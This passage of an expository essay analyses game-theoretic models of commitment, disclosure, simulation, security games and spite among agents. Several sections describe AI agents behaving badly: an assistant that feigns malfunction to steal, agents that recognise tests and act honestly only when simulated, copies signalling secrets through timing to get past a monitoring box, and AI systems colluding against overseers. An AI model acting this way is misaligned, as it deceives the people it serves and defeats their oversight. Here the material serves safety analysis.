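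The attestations were simulated, and Bottazzi and Park had to assume that a model discloses more because it feels more secure. Still, a false assurance might be enough for an attacker to get some models to disclose information. The same models might fail to benefit from real protection. In an earlier test by Bottazzi and Park, language models playing the board game *Diplomacy* formed fewer and weaker alliances when the rules included a promise of confidential negotiations.

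### Whether a spiteful agent would take the deal

The folk theorem applies to spiteful players because it places no restrictions on what players want. But efficiency is then judged by the players' own preferences, which can include wanting to harm others.

Suppose that A loses 1 by striking B's weak point instead of gaining 5. A strong B could then safely disclose everything to a selfish A, but any A with λ above 0.05 would strike, since the damage to B is 20. If the two sides can't pay each other, an outcome that includes this strike can be efficient, because cancelling the strike would make A worse off. If B can pay A not to strike, the price is (20λ − 1)/(1 + λ), which is 6 at λ = 0.5 and about 18 at λ = 10. B always prefers paying this to losing 20, so the strike is inefficient for any finite λ. But as λ grows, the payment approaches 20, and B saves almost nothing.

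If A is purely spiteful, the game is zero-sum and every outcome is efficient, including a war in which A strikes the weak point. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee of efficiency no longer protects B. In its introduction to the series, the Center on Long-Term Risk states that commitment and disclosure cannot by themselves solve conflict caused by such preferences.

A moderately spiteful A can still gain from the conditional deal. Replacing a war with a lottery at the same odds saves A its cost of fighting, *c*<sub>A</sub>, but deprives it of satisfaction worth λ*c*<sub>B</sub>. A therefore gains if λ is below *c*<sub>A</sub>/*c*<sub>B</sub>, which is 1 in the example. (With the original payoffs for strikes, the limit falls to 0.875, because an A with λ above 0.75 would otherwise have struck one of the two sites at random.) B can win over a more spiteful A by offering it better odds.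 At λ = 1, A would accept the deal if its chance of the prize rose from 30% to 31.25%.

A gives up little by promising not to use v, because A does not know v when it makes the promise. If B disclosed v first, A could demand compensation for every informed strike it gave up. B's safety therefore depends on A committing before B discloses v, and on A not having found the weak point some other way.

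### If the promise fails or the copy leaks

Once A knows v, spite makes breaking the promise more tempting. With the original payoffs, a selfish A would gain 5 by striking and an A with λ = 0.5 would gain 15, so deterring the spiteful A would take a penalty three times as large.

In the theorem, the device cannot deviate from its commitment. In practice, as DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge, B has to know that the code it has read is the code that governs A's behaviour. *Conditional Recall* (2025) mentions that someone may also modify the code after the inspection. B can see whether A strikes, but only after the damage is done. B would find it harder to detect that A had passed v to a third party, or had used it to plan an attack that appeared to have another purpose.

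If the box works, it avoids most of these problems, but deletion can't retrieve information that has already left it. The box must also detect leaks. With only two possible sites, the location of the weak point is a single bit, and A's copy could signal it by reporting its result early or late, or by which terms it agreed to. B's copy might notice this in the code of A's copy. The box could also release only results in a fixed format at a fixed time, but a copy could still send one bit by choosing whether to agree.

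The threat of deletion deters a spiteful agent less than a selfish one. Suppose a successful leak lets A strike and keep the deal, while a failed attempt leads to war. A selfish A would risk losing its gain of 10 from the deal for a strike worth 5, so it would try only if its chance of success were above two-thirds. At λ = 0.5, the deal is worth only 5 more to A than war, because A dislikes B's gain from it, and the strike is worth 15. A would then try if its chance of success were above one in four. B would end up with 50 if the attempt succeeded and 60 if it failed, so if B expected an attempt, it would do better to stay out of the box and fight.

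B is safest with both protections, so that A is still bound by its promise if the box leaks. The deposit from the previous section would also work here, because it would compensate B for a strike no matter how A had learned of the weak point.

### Partial progress can make conflict worse

Clifton's warning about partial progress applies to disclosure as well as commitment. The transition to perfect commitment and disclosure may also be difficult. An agent that stops to design a more transparent successor may fall behind its rivals, and agents may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can read each other's internals.

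In the example, better disclosure without commitment would not help a strong B, because B would still refuse inspection. If a rule required B to accept inspection, B would avoid the war but end up with 40 instead of 60.

Better commitment could harm B even if nobody discloses anything. Suppose A commits to fight and to strike one of the two sites at random unless B accepts 50. War with the strike would leave a strong B with 60 − 10 = 50 on average, so B gains nothing by refusing. A selfish A would lose on average by striking at random, so without a commitment device B could ignore the threat. With the device, A can take 50 instead of the 30 it would have got from the conditional deal. The folk theorem does not rule this out, because it guarantees a strong B only 50. If B has also committed to refusing anything below 60, A has to carry out its threat.

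If A's λ were above 0.75, A would carry out the random strike willingly, so B would have to take the threat seriously even if A could not commit to it.

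## The password game, in which a partner can simulate you

In a secure box, B's copy reveals its secrets only to another copy that cannot act on them. Without a box, A could run a copy of B and watch, which game theorists call simulation. This can show A what B is about to do, as well as the strength of B's army or the location of a weak point. Simulation can make a partnership possible or ruin one that worked without it.

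### Checking an assistant before trusting it

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, begin with a case where simulation helps. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the assistant cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If Bobble has told it to defect, it pretends to malfunction and takes all $150,000. The payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first, are:

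| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Bobble gains by defecting whenever Alice trusts the assistant. Alice expects this and walks out, so both get nothing.

Bobble then shares some of the source code, and Alice can pay a programmer 7 to run the assistant in a sandbox. The run shows her exactly what it will do, and she trusts it only if it cooperates. If Alice always paid for the check, Bobble would never defect and she would be wasting her money. If she never paid, Bobble would always defect. In equilibrium, both randomise:

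- Bobble defects 7% of the time. Trusting blindly then costs Alice 0.07 × 100 = 7 on average, which is also the price of a simulation.
- Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly. Defecting therefore earns Bobble 150 one time in six, or 25 on average, the same as cooperating.

Alice gains 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25 and Bobble gains 25. The old equilibrium is still possible, because Alice has no reason to spend resources on a check if she is confident that Bobble will defect.

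Alice simulates Bobble five times in six, and lowering the cost of simulation doesn't change this, because her rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. A lower cost instead makes Bobble defect less often, and at a cost of 1 it defects only 1% of the time. Above a cost of 20, simulating is no longer worth it to Alice and cooperation collapses.

The paper's Theorem 5 extends the result to what it calls generalised trust games, in which both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to one action before the other moved. The theorem assumes that whenever two replies to an action are equally good for the simulator, they are also equally good for the other player. If simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, some equilibrium with simulation leaves both players strictly better off than any equilibrium without it.

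### Guessing a partner's password

Kovařík and colleagues also give an example in which simulation creates the distrust. Alice proposes a startup to Bob. If he accepts, the business succeeds and each earns 100. Bob puts his profit in a savings account protected by a four-letter password. Alice can leave the account alone or make one guess at the password.

| What happens | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
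| Alice leaves the account alone | 100 | 100 |
| Alice guesses correctly | 200 | −10 |
| Alice guesses wrongly | −999 | 123 |

Bob's −10 represents the opportunities he gave up to work with Alice, and her −999 represents a prison sentence. For Bob's 123, the paper cites a review of research on schadenfreude, or pleasure in another person's misfortune. If the extra 23 is his pleasure at Alice's loss of 1,099, Bob's own λ is about 0.02.

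There are 26<sup>4</sup> = 456,976 possible passwords, and Alice would need a 92% chance of being right before a guess was worth the risk. So she doesn't guess, Bob accepts her proposal, and each earns 100.

If Alice can simulate Bob, she can find out which password he will choose. Stealing his money then earns her 200 minus the cost of the simulation, so she is tempted whenever simulation costs less than 100. Bob therefore expects to end up with −10 and turns her down. Both are worse off than if she couldn't simulate him, even though she is free not to. Promising not to simulate him doesn't help, because once he has accepted, she would gain by breaking her promise.

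If we assume that both players get 0 when Bob declines, and simulation costs 7, then in equilibrium Bob accepts 7% of the time and Alice simulates ten times in eleven. Bob gets 0 on average and Alice gets 7. Her average payoff equals the cost of simulation for any cost up to 100, so she would be better off if simulation cost more.

Bob could try to raise the cost of simulation, for example by obfuscating his code. But if the two examples described the same partnership, simulation would have to cost less than 20 for Alice to check Bob's honesty and at least 100 to protect his password, which is impossible.

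### Simulation that cannot predict a random draw

The password example assumes that Alice can predict the result of Bob's random choices. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) call this pure-strategy simulation. They compare it with mixed-strategy simulation, which reveals only the probabilities of Bob's possible actions.

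Suppose Bob sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors, and the robot picks each move with probability one third. With pure-strategy simulation, Alice learns the robot's move, so she wins every time. With mixed-strategy simulation, she learns only that all three moves are equally likely, which doesn't help her. However, if Bob himself picks at random among a robot that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, either form of simulation reveals the move, because Bob has already made the random choice by the time Alice simulates the robot.

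In practice, the difference depends on where the randomness comes from. Many programs calculate their "random" numbers from a stored starting value, so anyone with a full copy can calculate the same numbers. A device that measures physical noise at the moment of use does not have this weakness. Timing also matters, because a copy of Bob made after he chooses his password may contain it.

If Bob's password comes from a draw that Alice can't predict, mixed-strategy simulation does not threaten the partnership, whatever the simulation cost. The paper's Theorem 5.11 states that in some games mixed-strategy simulation creates equilibria that are better for both players, while pure-strategy simulation does not. The proof adds a password stage to a game about trust. One of three possible passwords protects Bob's profit *x*. If Alice guesses right, she gains *x* + 1 (the extra 1 is for "feeling smug")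 and Bob loses the same amount. If she guesses wrong, she loses 2(*x* + 1) and Bob loses nothing. Three passwords are enough to deter a selfish Alice from guessing if she can't predict the draw.

If she can predict it, the probability that Bob refuses to play is at least 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of simulation. In the proof, *c* is below 0.1 and a refusal leaves both players with −200, so both average less than −170. Without simulation, they could have had 0 by agreeing to play and then not trusting each other.

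### How Bob exploits a simulator that sees only probabilities

The unpredictability that protects Bob's password can also hide his dishonesty. Kovařík and colleagues show this with a slightly different trust game. Alice can lend Bob 100, and his robot will either cooperate, which earns them 20 each, or steal the 100. Alice can pay 2 to simulate the robot, but this reveals only the probability that it will cooperate.

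Suppose Bob plans to submit a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice won't walk out over a 1% risk of theft. The same reasoning applies down to 85%, where Alice's expected gain from trusting the robot is 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 100 = 2, just enough to cover the cost of the simulation.

But Bob can go further. Once Alice has paid for the simulation, she can't get her money back by walking out, so she will trust any robot that gives her more than 0 from then on. The limit is 100/120, or about 83.3%. At 83.5%, trusting the robot is worth 0.2, so Alice trusts it but ends up 1.8 worse off than if she had never simulated. She foresees this, so she doesn't simulate. If she then trusted Bob blindly, he would steal everything, so she walks out, just as she would if she couldn't simulate him.

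Pure-strategy simulation prevents this because Alice can see in advance whether the robot will steal from her on this occasion. A robot that cooperates 99% of the time gains nothing over one that always cooperates, since she would walk out the other 1% of the time.

The paper's Theorem 5.1 extends the negative result to any game in which the simulated player sees the simulator's move before replying. The reply must be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other reply would be better for both players. Bob can then plan replies that leave Alice with no more than she could have secured for herself, so she has nothing to gain from simulating him.

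Mixed-strategy simulation works better if Alice can also trust Bob partially. In another version of the game, she can choose an arrangement that earns them 10 each if the robot cooperates and lets it steal only 25 if it defects. She prefers this partial trust to full trust if the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time. Bob wants full trust, so he doesn't set the rate any lower. In equilibrium, he mostly submits a robot with that cooperation rate and occasionally one that always steals, while Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts him partially without checking. With a simulation cost of 2, Bob submits the thieving robot 8% of the time and Alice simulates 31% of the time. She gains about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2.

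The table gives Alice's and Bob's average payoffs in these equilibria. Simulation costs 2 in the trust games and 7 in the password game.

| Game | No simulation | Alice predicts the exact action | Alice learns only the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trust | 0, 0 | 17.6, 20 | 0, 0 |
| Trust with a partial option | 0, 0 | 17.6, 20 | 3.4, 17.2 |
| Four-letter password | 100, 100 | 7, 0 | 100, 100 |

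Kovařík and colleagues prove that deciding whether mixed-strategy simulation helps in a given game is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large game.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also treat access as a matter of degree. In their model, a designer decides what each program learns about its opponent, from the exact program to nothing, in the form of a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might be. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation, both in equilibrium and when successful programs spread through a population. They consider this a danger, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other might cooperate against their overseers. Their results don't conflict with the password game, because a player in the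 prisoner's dilemma has no secret that an opponent could use to rob it.

### A simulator that values the other's losses

Neither paper on simulation covers spite. In both, Alice maximises her own payoff once she has simulated Bob, and in the 2024 paper she also breaks ties in his favour. The calculations below extend their examples by having Alice maximise her own payoff minus λ times Bob's.

Moderate spite does little harm in the game with Bobble. Alice minds a theft more, because it enriches Bobble as well as costing her money. Bobble must therefore defect less often to keep her willing to trust it blindly. At λ = 0.5, it defects 4% of the time instead of 7%, and Alice's average gain in money rises to 17.5. But she gets less satisfaction from a successful partnership, because Bobble profits from it too. When λ is above about 0.71, that satisfaction no longer covers the cost of simulation,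 and she walks out.

Spite matters much more when Bob has adjusted his behaviour to a selfish Alice, because he has left her almost nothing to lose by walking out. At a cooperation rate of 83.5%, trusting the robot is worth only 0.2 to her, while Bob expects to gain 33.2. By walking out, she gives up 0.2 to deprive him of 33.2, so she will do it if λ is above about 0.006.

The extreme case is an exact tie, where Alice loses nothing by hurting Bob. Kovařík and colleagues concede that Alice might not break ties in his favour, but add that he could counter this with a tiny change to his probabilities. Ties of this type are common. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then replies. It shows that if the leader's best commitment requires real randomisation, then for almost all payoffs the follower has another, equally good reply that hurts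 the leader.

A tiny change is enough for Bob only if Alice is selfish. Otherwise, the cooperation rate he needs is

100(1 + λ)/(120 + 80λ),

which is about 86% at λ = 0.1, 94% at λ = 0.5 and 100% at λ = 1. Bob therefore needs to know λ, or to leave a generous margin. Alice's spite doesn't make simulation worthwhile in the simple trust game, however. If Bob knows λ, he can lower the robot's cooperation rate to her new limit, and she again has no reason to pay for a look.

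In the password game, spite makes theft more attractive. Stealing from Bob is worth 100 + 110λ more to Alice than leaving his account alone, so at λ = 0.5 simulation would have to cost at least 155 to protect him, up from 100 without spite. A random password that she can't predict still protects him. Even if Alice cared only about hurting Bob, she would not guess blindly, because a wrong guess would please him.

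That protection depends on the payoffs. In the version with three passwords, a wrong guess doesn't affect Bob, and Alice guesses blindly if λ is above 3. With *N* equally likely passwords, the threshold is 2*N* − 3, so using four random letters would raise it to more than 900,000. Bob can usually add randomness easily, so he can protect a password against a very spiteful partner without knowing how spiteful she is.

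If Alice is purely spiteful, the game is zero-sum. Kovařík and colleagues prove that pure-strategy simulation can never leave the simulated player, here Bob, better off in such a game. Mixed-strategy simulation need not leave him worse off, because he can choose his probabilities to guarantee himself a minimum average payoff even if Alice knows them. But this minimum may be very low if all his options have serious flaws.

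### Flaws that stay the same in every run

Bob can hide his choice of password because he has many options that serve him equally well. Other weaknesses don't depend on a random choice. Suppose the bank's recovery page has a bug that lets anyone who answers a certain question lock Bob out of his account permanently. A simulation that includes the recovery page can expose this bug even if it can't predict random numbers, and a longer password won't protect Bob from it.

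Suppose Alice gains nothing by locking Bob out, that it costs her 5 in lost business, and that it leaves him with −10 instead of 100. A selfish Alice would leave the account alone. If she already knew about the bug, a spiteful Alice would use it when λ was above 5/110, or about 0.05. If she must first pay 7 for a simulation to find it, the threshold rises to 12/110, or about 0.11. At a simulation cost of 50, it would be 0.5. Making Bob harder to analyse therefore gives him some protection against mild spite.

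This protection lasts only until someone finds the bug. Alice needs to run the simulation only once, and she could then use the result against every customer of the same bank, or give it to someone who dislikes Bob more than she does. A random password doesn't have this problem, since knowing how one customer's password was drawn doesn't help anyone guess the next customer's.

In the ten-site example, the weak point was also fixed, so mixed-strategy simulation would have given A the whole map. A defender can sometimes make a fixed weakness unpredictable, for instance by moving a guard between entrances at random. This works only if the guard can cover the weak entrance and the attacker can't watch the guard before choosing where to strike.

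### Simulating the attacker

Bob can also run a copy of Alice and refuse to deal with her if the copy attacks him. But an attacker can use randomness too. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) has an example of an AI agent that manages a user's money. The agent gets 1 if it invests the money and 3 if it steals it. The user first simulates the agent once, and gives it no money to manage if it steals in the simulation. The agent cannot tell whether it is in the simulation or managing real money.

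If the agent steals with probability *q*, it passes the test with probability 1 − *q* and then earns 1 + 2*q* on average. Its expected payoff, (1 − *q*)(1 + 2*q*), is largest at *q* = 1/4, where it equals 9/8, slightly more than the 1 it would get from being honest. At that *q*, the user loses the money in 3/4 × 1/4, or about 19%, of cases.

A spiteful agent would value the theft at more than 3 and take a greater risk. However, the chance that it passes the test and then steals is (1 − *q*)*q*, which is never more than 25%. With two tests the maximum is about 15%, and with ten it is about 3.5%. Unlike the penalties in the earlier examples, these limits don't depend on λ, so Bob can use them without knowing how spiteful Alice is. He still needs to consider how much she could destroy, since even a 3.5% chance of a catastrophe may be too high.

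The limits apply only if Bob runs the tests. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes a simulator that tests an agent only some of the time. In one example, the agent gets 10 for an action that is bad for the simulator and 1 for a good one. The simulator tests it with probability 4/5, and at most twice. If the second test also happens with probability 4/5, the agent does best by choosing the bad action about 45% of the time. One time in five it faces no test, which is enough to make misbehaviour attractive. The paper also considers simulators that test an agent in several different scenarios. This matters if Alice is vengeful, because a test in which nobody has wronged her would not reveal her vengefulness.

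All of these results require that the agent cannot recognise a test. If it can, the agent in the first example will invest during the simulation and steal afterwards, which earns it the full 3. Kovařík and colleagues expect tests to become harder to disguise as agents grow more capable and situations more complicated. Alice has an easier task when she looks for a flaw in Bob, because the bug in his bank's recovery page will still be there even if his copy recognises the test and behaves perfectly.

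## Publishing a defence policy while hiding the guard's position

Security games model how to place guards when an attacker may be watching them. The defender has fewer guards than targets, and the attacker decides where to strike after learning something about the defence. A guard at a target reduces both the defender's loss and the attacker's gain from a strike there. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes two programs that use such models. ARMOR schedules checkpoints and sniffer dogs at Los Angeles International Airport, and IRIS assigns US air marshals to flights.

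Most of these models assume that the attacker has watched long enough to learn how often each target has a guard, but doesn't know where the guards are today. The attacker would learn the same from mixed-strategy simulation, while pure-strategy simulation would also show today's positions.

### Two targets and one guard

Suppose a defender has two targets and one guard, who stops any strike on the target where they are standing. The defender loses 10 if a strike on the first target succeeds and 5 if a strike on the second succeeds. The attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, so the game is zero-sum.

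If the guard is at the first target with probability *x*, the expected damage is 10(1 − *x*) from a strike there and 5*x* from a strike on the second target. Both are about 3.3 when *x* = 2/3. Any other *x* would raise the expected damage at one target, and the attacker would strike that target.

Keeping the odds secret would not help against a competent attacker. Even if it knows nothing about the guard, it can strike the first target one third of the time and the second target two thirds of the time, which also does 3.3 in damage on average wherever the guard is. The defender can therefore publish its odds without increasing the damage it should expect.

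Revealing the guard's actual position increases the defender's loss. An attacker that sees it will always strike the other target, so the defender's best option is to guard the first target permanently and lose 5. If the attacker sees the position on only a fraction *q* of days, and otherwise knows only the odds, the two-thirds policy loses 10(1 + *q*)/3. That loss is 4 when the position leaks on one day in five. It reaches 5 when the position leaks on half of days, and beyond that point the defender gains nothing by moving the guard.

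With more guards, a leak about one target can expose the others. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives a zero-sum example with two guards and four targets. If the attacker strikes target 1 or 2, the defender gets 1 if it is guarded and −2 if it isn't. For targets 3 and 4, the defender gets 2 if the target is guarded and −1 if it isn't. If the attacker knows only the odds that each target is guarded, the defender can average 0 by covering targets 1 and 2 two thirds of the time each, and targets 3 and 4 one third of the time each. The table shows what happens if the attacker also learns before striking whether target 1 is guarded.

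| How the defender places its guards | Average payoff after the leak |
|---|---|
| At 1 and 2 two thirds of the time, otherwise at 3 and 4 | −1.33 |
| Same odds for each target, spread over all six pairs | −0.89 |
| One always at 1, the other at 2 (5/9), 3 (2/9) or 4 (2/9) | −0.33 |

The first two policies cover each target equally often, but under the first, an attacker that sees a guard at target 1 knows that targets 3 and 4 are unguarded. The third policy, which is the best possible, always guards target 1, so an attacker that looks there learns nothing. But the defender has to know which target might leak, and Xu, Jiang and colleagues show that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general.

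### When announcing the policy helps

If the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, a defender can gain by publishing its policy. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) study games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then makes its best reply. They prove that the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as those it could get if both sides chose at the same time.

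The gain can be large when the attacker can strike more than one target. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, one guard protects three targets and the attacker strikes two.

| Target | Defender's loss (guarded / unguarded) | Attacker's gain (guarded / unguarded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / 11 | 1 / 3 |
| 2 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 2 |
| 3 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 2 |

A guard at target 1 is useful mainly as a deterrent, so it does little good unless the attacker knows about it. If the attacker can't see the policy, the defender has no reason to guard target 1, because a guard there saves the defender only 1. The attacker works this out and strikes target 1 and one of the others, which costs the defender 12.5 on average. If the defender can publish its policy, it guards target 1 two thirds of the time and each of the others one sixth of the time. All three targets are then equally attractive to the attacker,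 and a tiny adjustment to the policy is enough to make it attack targets 2 and 3, which costs the defender only 5.

A defender often can't tell whether anyone is watching. Korzhyk and colleagues show that the defender doesn't need to know if the attacker can strike only one target and any guard assigned to several targets could also cover just some of them. In that case, the best policy to publish is also an equilibrium policy against an attacker that sees nothing. Air marshals don't meet the second condition because they must fly complete round trips. But in simulations with 1,000 random games for each setting, such fixed schedules caused a conflict between the two policies in fewer than 6% of games. Conflicts were much more common when the attacker could strike two or three targets at once.

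### When hiding strength works better

Publishing the odds in the two-target example did not harm the defender because it had no other secret that the odds could reveal. Guo, An and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, consider a defender that can also hide how many guards it has.

In their example, a police station protects three districts. It loses 12 if an attacker strikes A or B while that district is unguarded, and 2 if the same happens in C. The station has one patrol on half of all days and two on the rest. If it reveals everything except where the patrols are, it loses 6 on average on one-patrol days and 1.5 on two-patrol days. If it instead always shows one patrol and sends any second one out in plain clothes, the attacker can't tell which sort of day it is. The attacker then expects to gain 3 from striking A or B, and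 ignores C. On two-patrol days the station guards both A and B and loses nothing, so its average loss across all days falls from 3.75 to 3.

Guo and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games this type of secrecy is never worse for the defender than commitment, however many guards the defender has. But if the example is changed so that the police gain 8 by catching an attacker in C, they would rather announce two patrols and draw the attacker there, which gives them 0.5 on average instead of 0. In simulations, secrecy did better on average only when the defender's payoffs were at least about 93% the opposite of the attacker's, with the rest random. The exact figure means little because the payoffs were artificial, but it suggests that secrecy quickly loses its advantage once the two sides share some interests. Secrecy also requires that the attacker can't count the plain-clothes patrols, which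 it could do if it could inspect the station's internals.

A defender can also publish a vague policy. *The Value of Ambiguous Commitments in Multi-Follower Games* (Collina, Derr and Roth, 2024) discusses leaders that announce a range of odds to followers who judge each option by its worst case. In the two-target example, the defender could announce that it guards the first target between 50% and 80% of the time. A strike on the first target would then do at least 2 in damage and a strike on the second at least 2.5, so a cautious attacker would choose the second. If the defender actually guards the first target 50% of the time, it loses 2.5 instead of 3.3. However, an attacker that randomises between the targets can still do 3.3 in damage, whatever the defender announces.

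### An announcement that is only half true

In *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (2015), Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues propose that the defender reveal something about that day's guard placement after the attacker has picked a target. Their example involves air marshals, and the numbers below are for nine marshals and 20 identical flights. If the attacker attacks a flight without a marshal, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 2. If a marshal is aboard, the attacker loses 1 and the defender gains 1. If there is no attack, both get 0.

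Each flight has a marshal 45% of the time, so an attack gains the attacker 0.1 on average. The attacker therefore goes ahead, and the defender loses 0.65 on average.

Now suppose the captain announces a marshal on every flight that has one and on 82% of those that don't. The attacker knows this rule but can't tell which announcements are true. It hears an announcement on 90% of flights, and half are true, so attacking after one gains it nothing on average. If it holds back on those flights, it attacks only on the 10% without an announcement, and the defender's loss falls to 0.2.

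An attacker that could check the announcement would attack only the 55% of flights without a marshal. The defender would lose 1.1, more than if the captain had stayed silent. The attacker has to believe that the captain follows the rule, so inspection would help the defender if it showed the attacker that rule, but would hurt the defender if it also showed who was aboard.

This method works because both sides want to avoid some attacks. Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues show that it never helps in a zero-sum game, where there are no such attacks.

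### Protection as a signal of weakness

A defender that hides its weak points may still reveal them by protecting them. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, models a defender that knows how vulnerable its sites are and an attacker that sees only how the defender allocates its resources. Spending more on a vulnerable site reduces the damage from an attack there, but it may also show the attacker where to strike.

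Suppose a defender has one guard and two sites, each worth 10. A strike on the first site normally succeeds 10% of the time, but one time in five the site has a flaw that raises this to 90%. A strike on the second site succeeds 50% of the time. Placing the guard at a site lowers a strike's chance of success there by 20 percentage points, if that chance was at least 20%.

If the guard always stays at the second site, a strike there succeeds 30% of the time. A strike on the first site succeeds 26% of the time on average, so an attacker that can't see the flaw strikes the second site, and the defender loses 3 even when the first site has the flaw. If the defender instead moves the guard to the first site whenever the flaw is present, an attacker that knows this rule and sees the guard there will infer that the flaw is present. It will strike the first site, where it succeeds 70% of the time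 despite the guard, and the defender will lose 7.

Powell finds that the need for secrecy generally outweighs the need for protection when an extra unit of resources does no more good at more vulnerable sites than at others. The defender then allocates its resources the same way wherever it is vulnerable. If extra resources do more good at the more vulnerable sites, protecting them may be worth the risk of revealing which they are.

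Inspection would undermine this secrecy. An attacker that could see the flaw would strike the first site whenever the flaw was present. The defender would then lose 9 if it left the guard at the second site but only 7 if it moved the guard, so it would do better to move it. Software repairs can also signal a flaw, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can see what was wrong and use it against copies that have not been updated.

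### When the attacker ranks targets by the victim's loss

Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, study a defender that does not know the attacker's preferences. The attacker sees how the defender allocates its resources, so protecting one location makes attacks on the others more likely, according to a 2005 draft of the paper. The defender can use this to influence where the attacker strikes. It sometimes leaves a location undefended, or prefers it to be more vulnerable even when protection is free.

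This is risky if the attacker might be spiteful. Suppose a household keeps family records, which it values at 10, and a cash box worth 5. A thief would gain 1 from the records and 5 from the cash. The household has one guard and publishes its odds. An attacker with spite weight λ values the records at 1 + 10λ and the cash at 5 + 5λ, which gives these results:

| Time spent guarding the records | Loss if the attacker goes for the cash | It prefers the cash if λ is below | Loss if it goes for the records |
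|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.83 | 0 | 8.33 |
| 3/10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 7 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 2/3 | 3.33 | any value | 3.33 |

The policy in the first row works best against an ordinary thief, who is indifferent between the two targets and needs only a slight incentive to choose the cash. But an attacker with even a little spite will choose the records, and the household then loses ten times as much. The last policy limits the loss to 3.33 against any attacker that knows only the odds. If the household must choose between treating the attacker as an ordinary thief and as purely spiteful, it should use the last policy when it thinks the chance of pure spite is above one in three.

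At exactly one in three, reading the attacker's preferences would halve the household's expected loss, from 3.33 to 1.67. A spiteful attacker therefore benefits from posing as a thief. *Choosing what to protect*, a later paper with almost the same title as Bier and colleagues', describes a model by Nikoofal and Zhuang with a more cautious defender. This defender knows only a range for each of the attacker's valuations and leaves no target undefended.

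Spite also weakens the deterrence that made publishing worthwhile in Korzhyk and colleagues' example. If λ is above zero, the attacker will strike target 1 under the published policy, because a strike there hurts the defender most. Permanently guarding target 1 would still deter the attacker if λ were below 1/7, but not if it were higher.

The captain's announcements are also less useful against a spiteful attacker, because a smaller share of them can be false. With the rule adjusted to λ, announcements save the defender 0.45/(1 + 2λ), which is 0.45 against a selfish attacker and 0.15 at λ = 1. If the captain keeps the original rule, any attacker with λ above zero will ignore the announcements and attack.

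As λ grows, the attacker's interests move closer to the opposite of the defender's. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that this makes hiding the number of guards more likely to be better than announcing it. But they varied the defender's payoffs rather than the attacker's, so their 93% figure cannot be converted into a value of λ.

A spiteful attacker's one disadvantage is that it needs to know what its victim would lose. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that an attacker that sees the odds of each site being guarded does not need to know the defender's payoffs, but this is true only if the attacker cares only about its own gain. Suppose a purely spiteful attacker can't tell which of two sites is worth 10 to the defender and which 5, and can't see how often either is guarded. The defender can guard the more valuable site all the time, and the attacker, choosing blindly, does 2.5 in damage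 on average. Publishing the odds would help the attacker work out which site is which, and the average loss would be at least 3.3. The defender could still safely publish the rule "guard whatever is worth most to us", as long as nobody else knew which site that was.

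## Spiteful bidding and money-burning experiments

In an auction, a spiteful rival who knows the most a bidder would pay can tell how much that bidder stands to lose. In a second-price (Vickrey) auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the runner-up's bid. Suppose an item is worth 60 to A and 100 to B. If each bids its own value, B wins, pays 60 and gains 40.

A selfish A has no reason to bid anything but 60, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. But if A loses, its bid sets the price B pays. If A is spiteful and knows that B will bid 100, it can bid 99, which cuts B's gain to 1. This costs A nothing, so any λ above zero is enough to motivate the higher bid. Brandt and Weiß concluded that the Vickrey auction is unsuitable when some agents are "antisocial" and want to reduce their competitors' profits as well as increase their own.

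If A does not know B's value, a high bid is risky because A may win and have to pay more than 60. Sharma and Sandholm (2010), in *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions*, derive the best bids when each side knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything within a range. Suppose the range is 0 to 100, B is selfish, and A has already overbid by *x*. Bidding one more unit raises B's payment by 1 if B's value is above A's new bid, which is true (40 − *x*)% of the time. In about 1% of cases, the extra unit makes A win the item and pay *x* more than it is worth to A. The two effects balance when λ(40 − *x*) = *x*, so A bids 60 + 40λ/(1 + λ).

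The table shows what this means when B's actual value is 100. The last column assumes that B bids 100 whatever A does.

| A's λ | A's bid without knowing B's value | B's gain | B's gain if A knows its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 63.6 | 36.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 73.3 | 26.7 | 1 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 1 |

Hiding its value protects B most when spite is mild. It is worth about 35 to B when λ is 0.1, but only 19 when λ is 1.

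### What B can do if A knows its value

If B expects A to bid 99, it can bid 70 instead of 100, leaving A to pay 70 for an item it values at 60. B gives up a gain of only 1, so A's attack is riskier than it looks.

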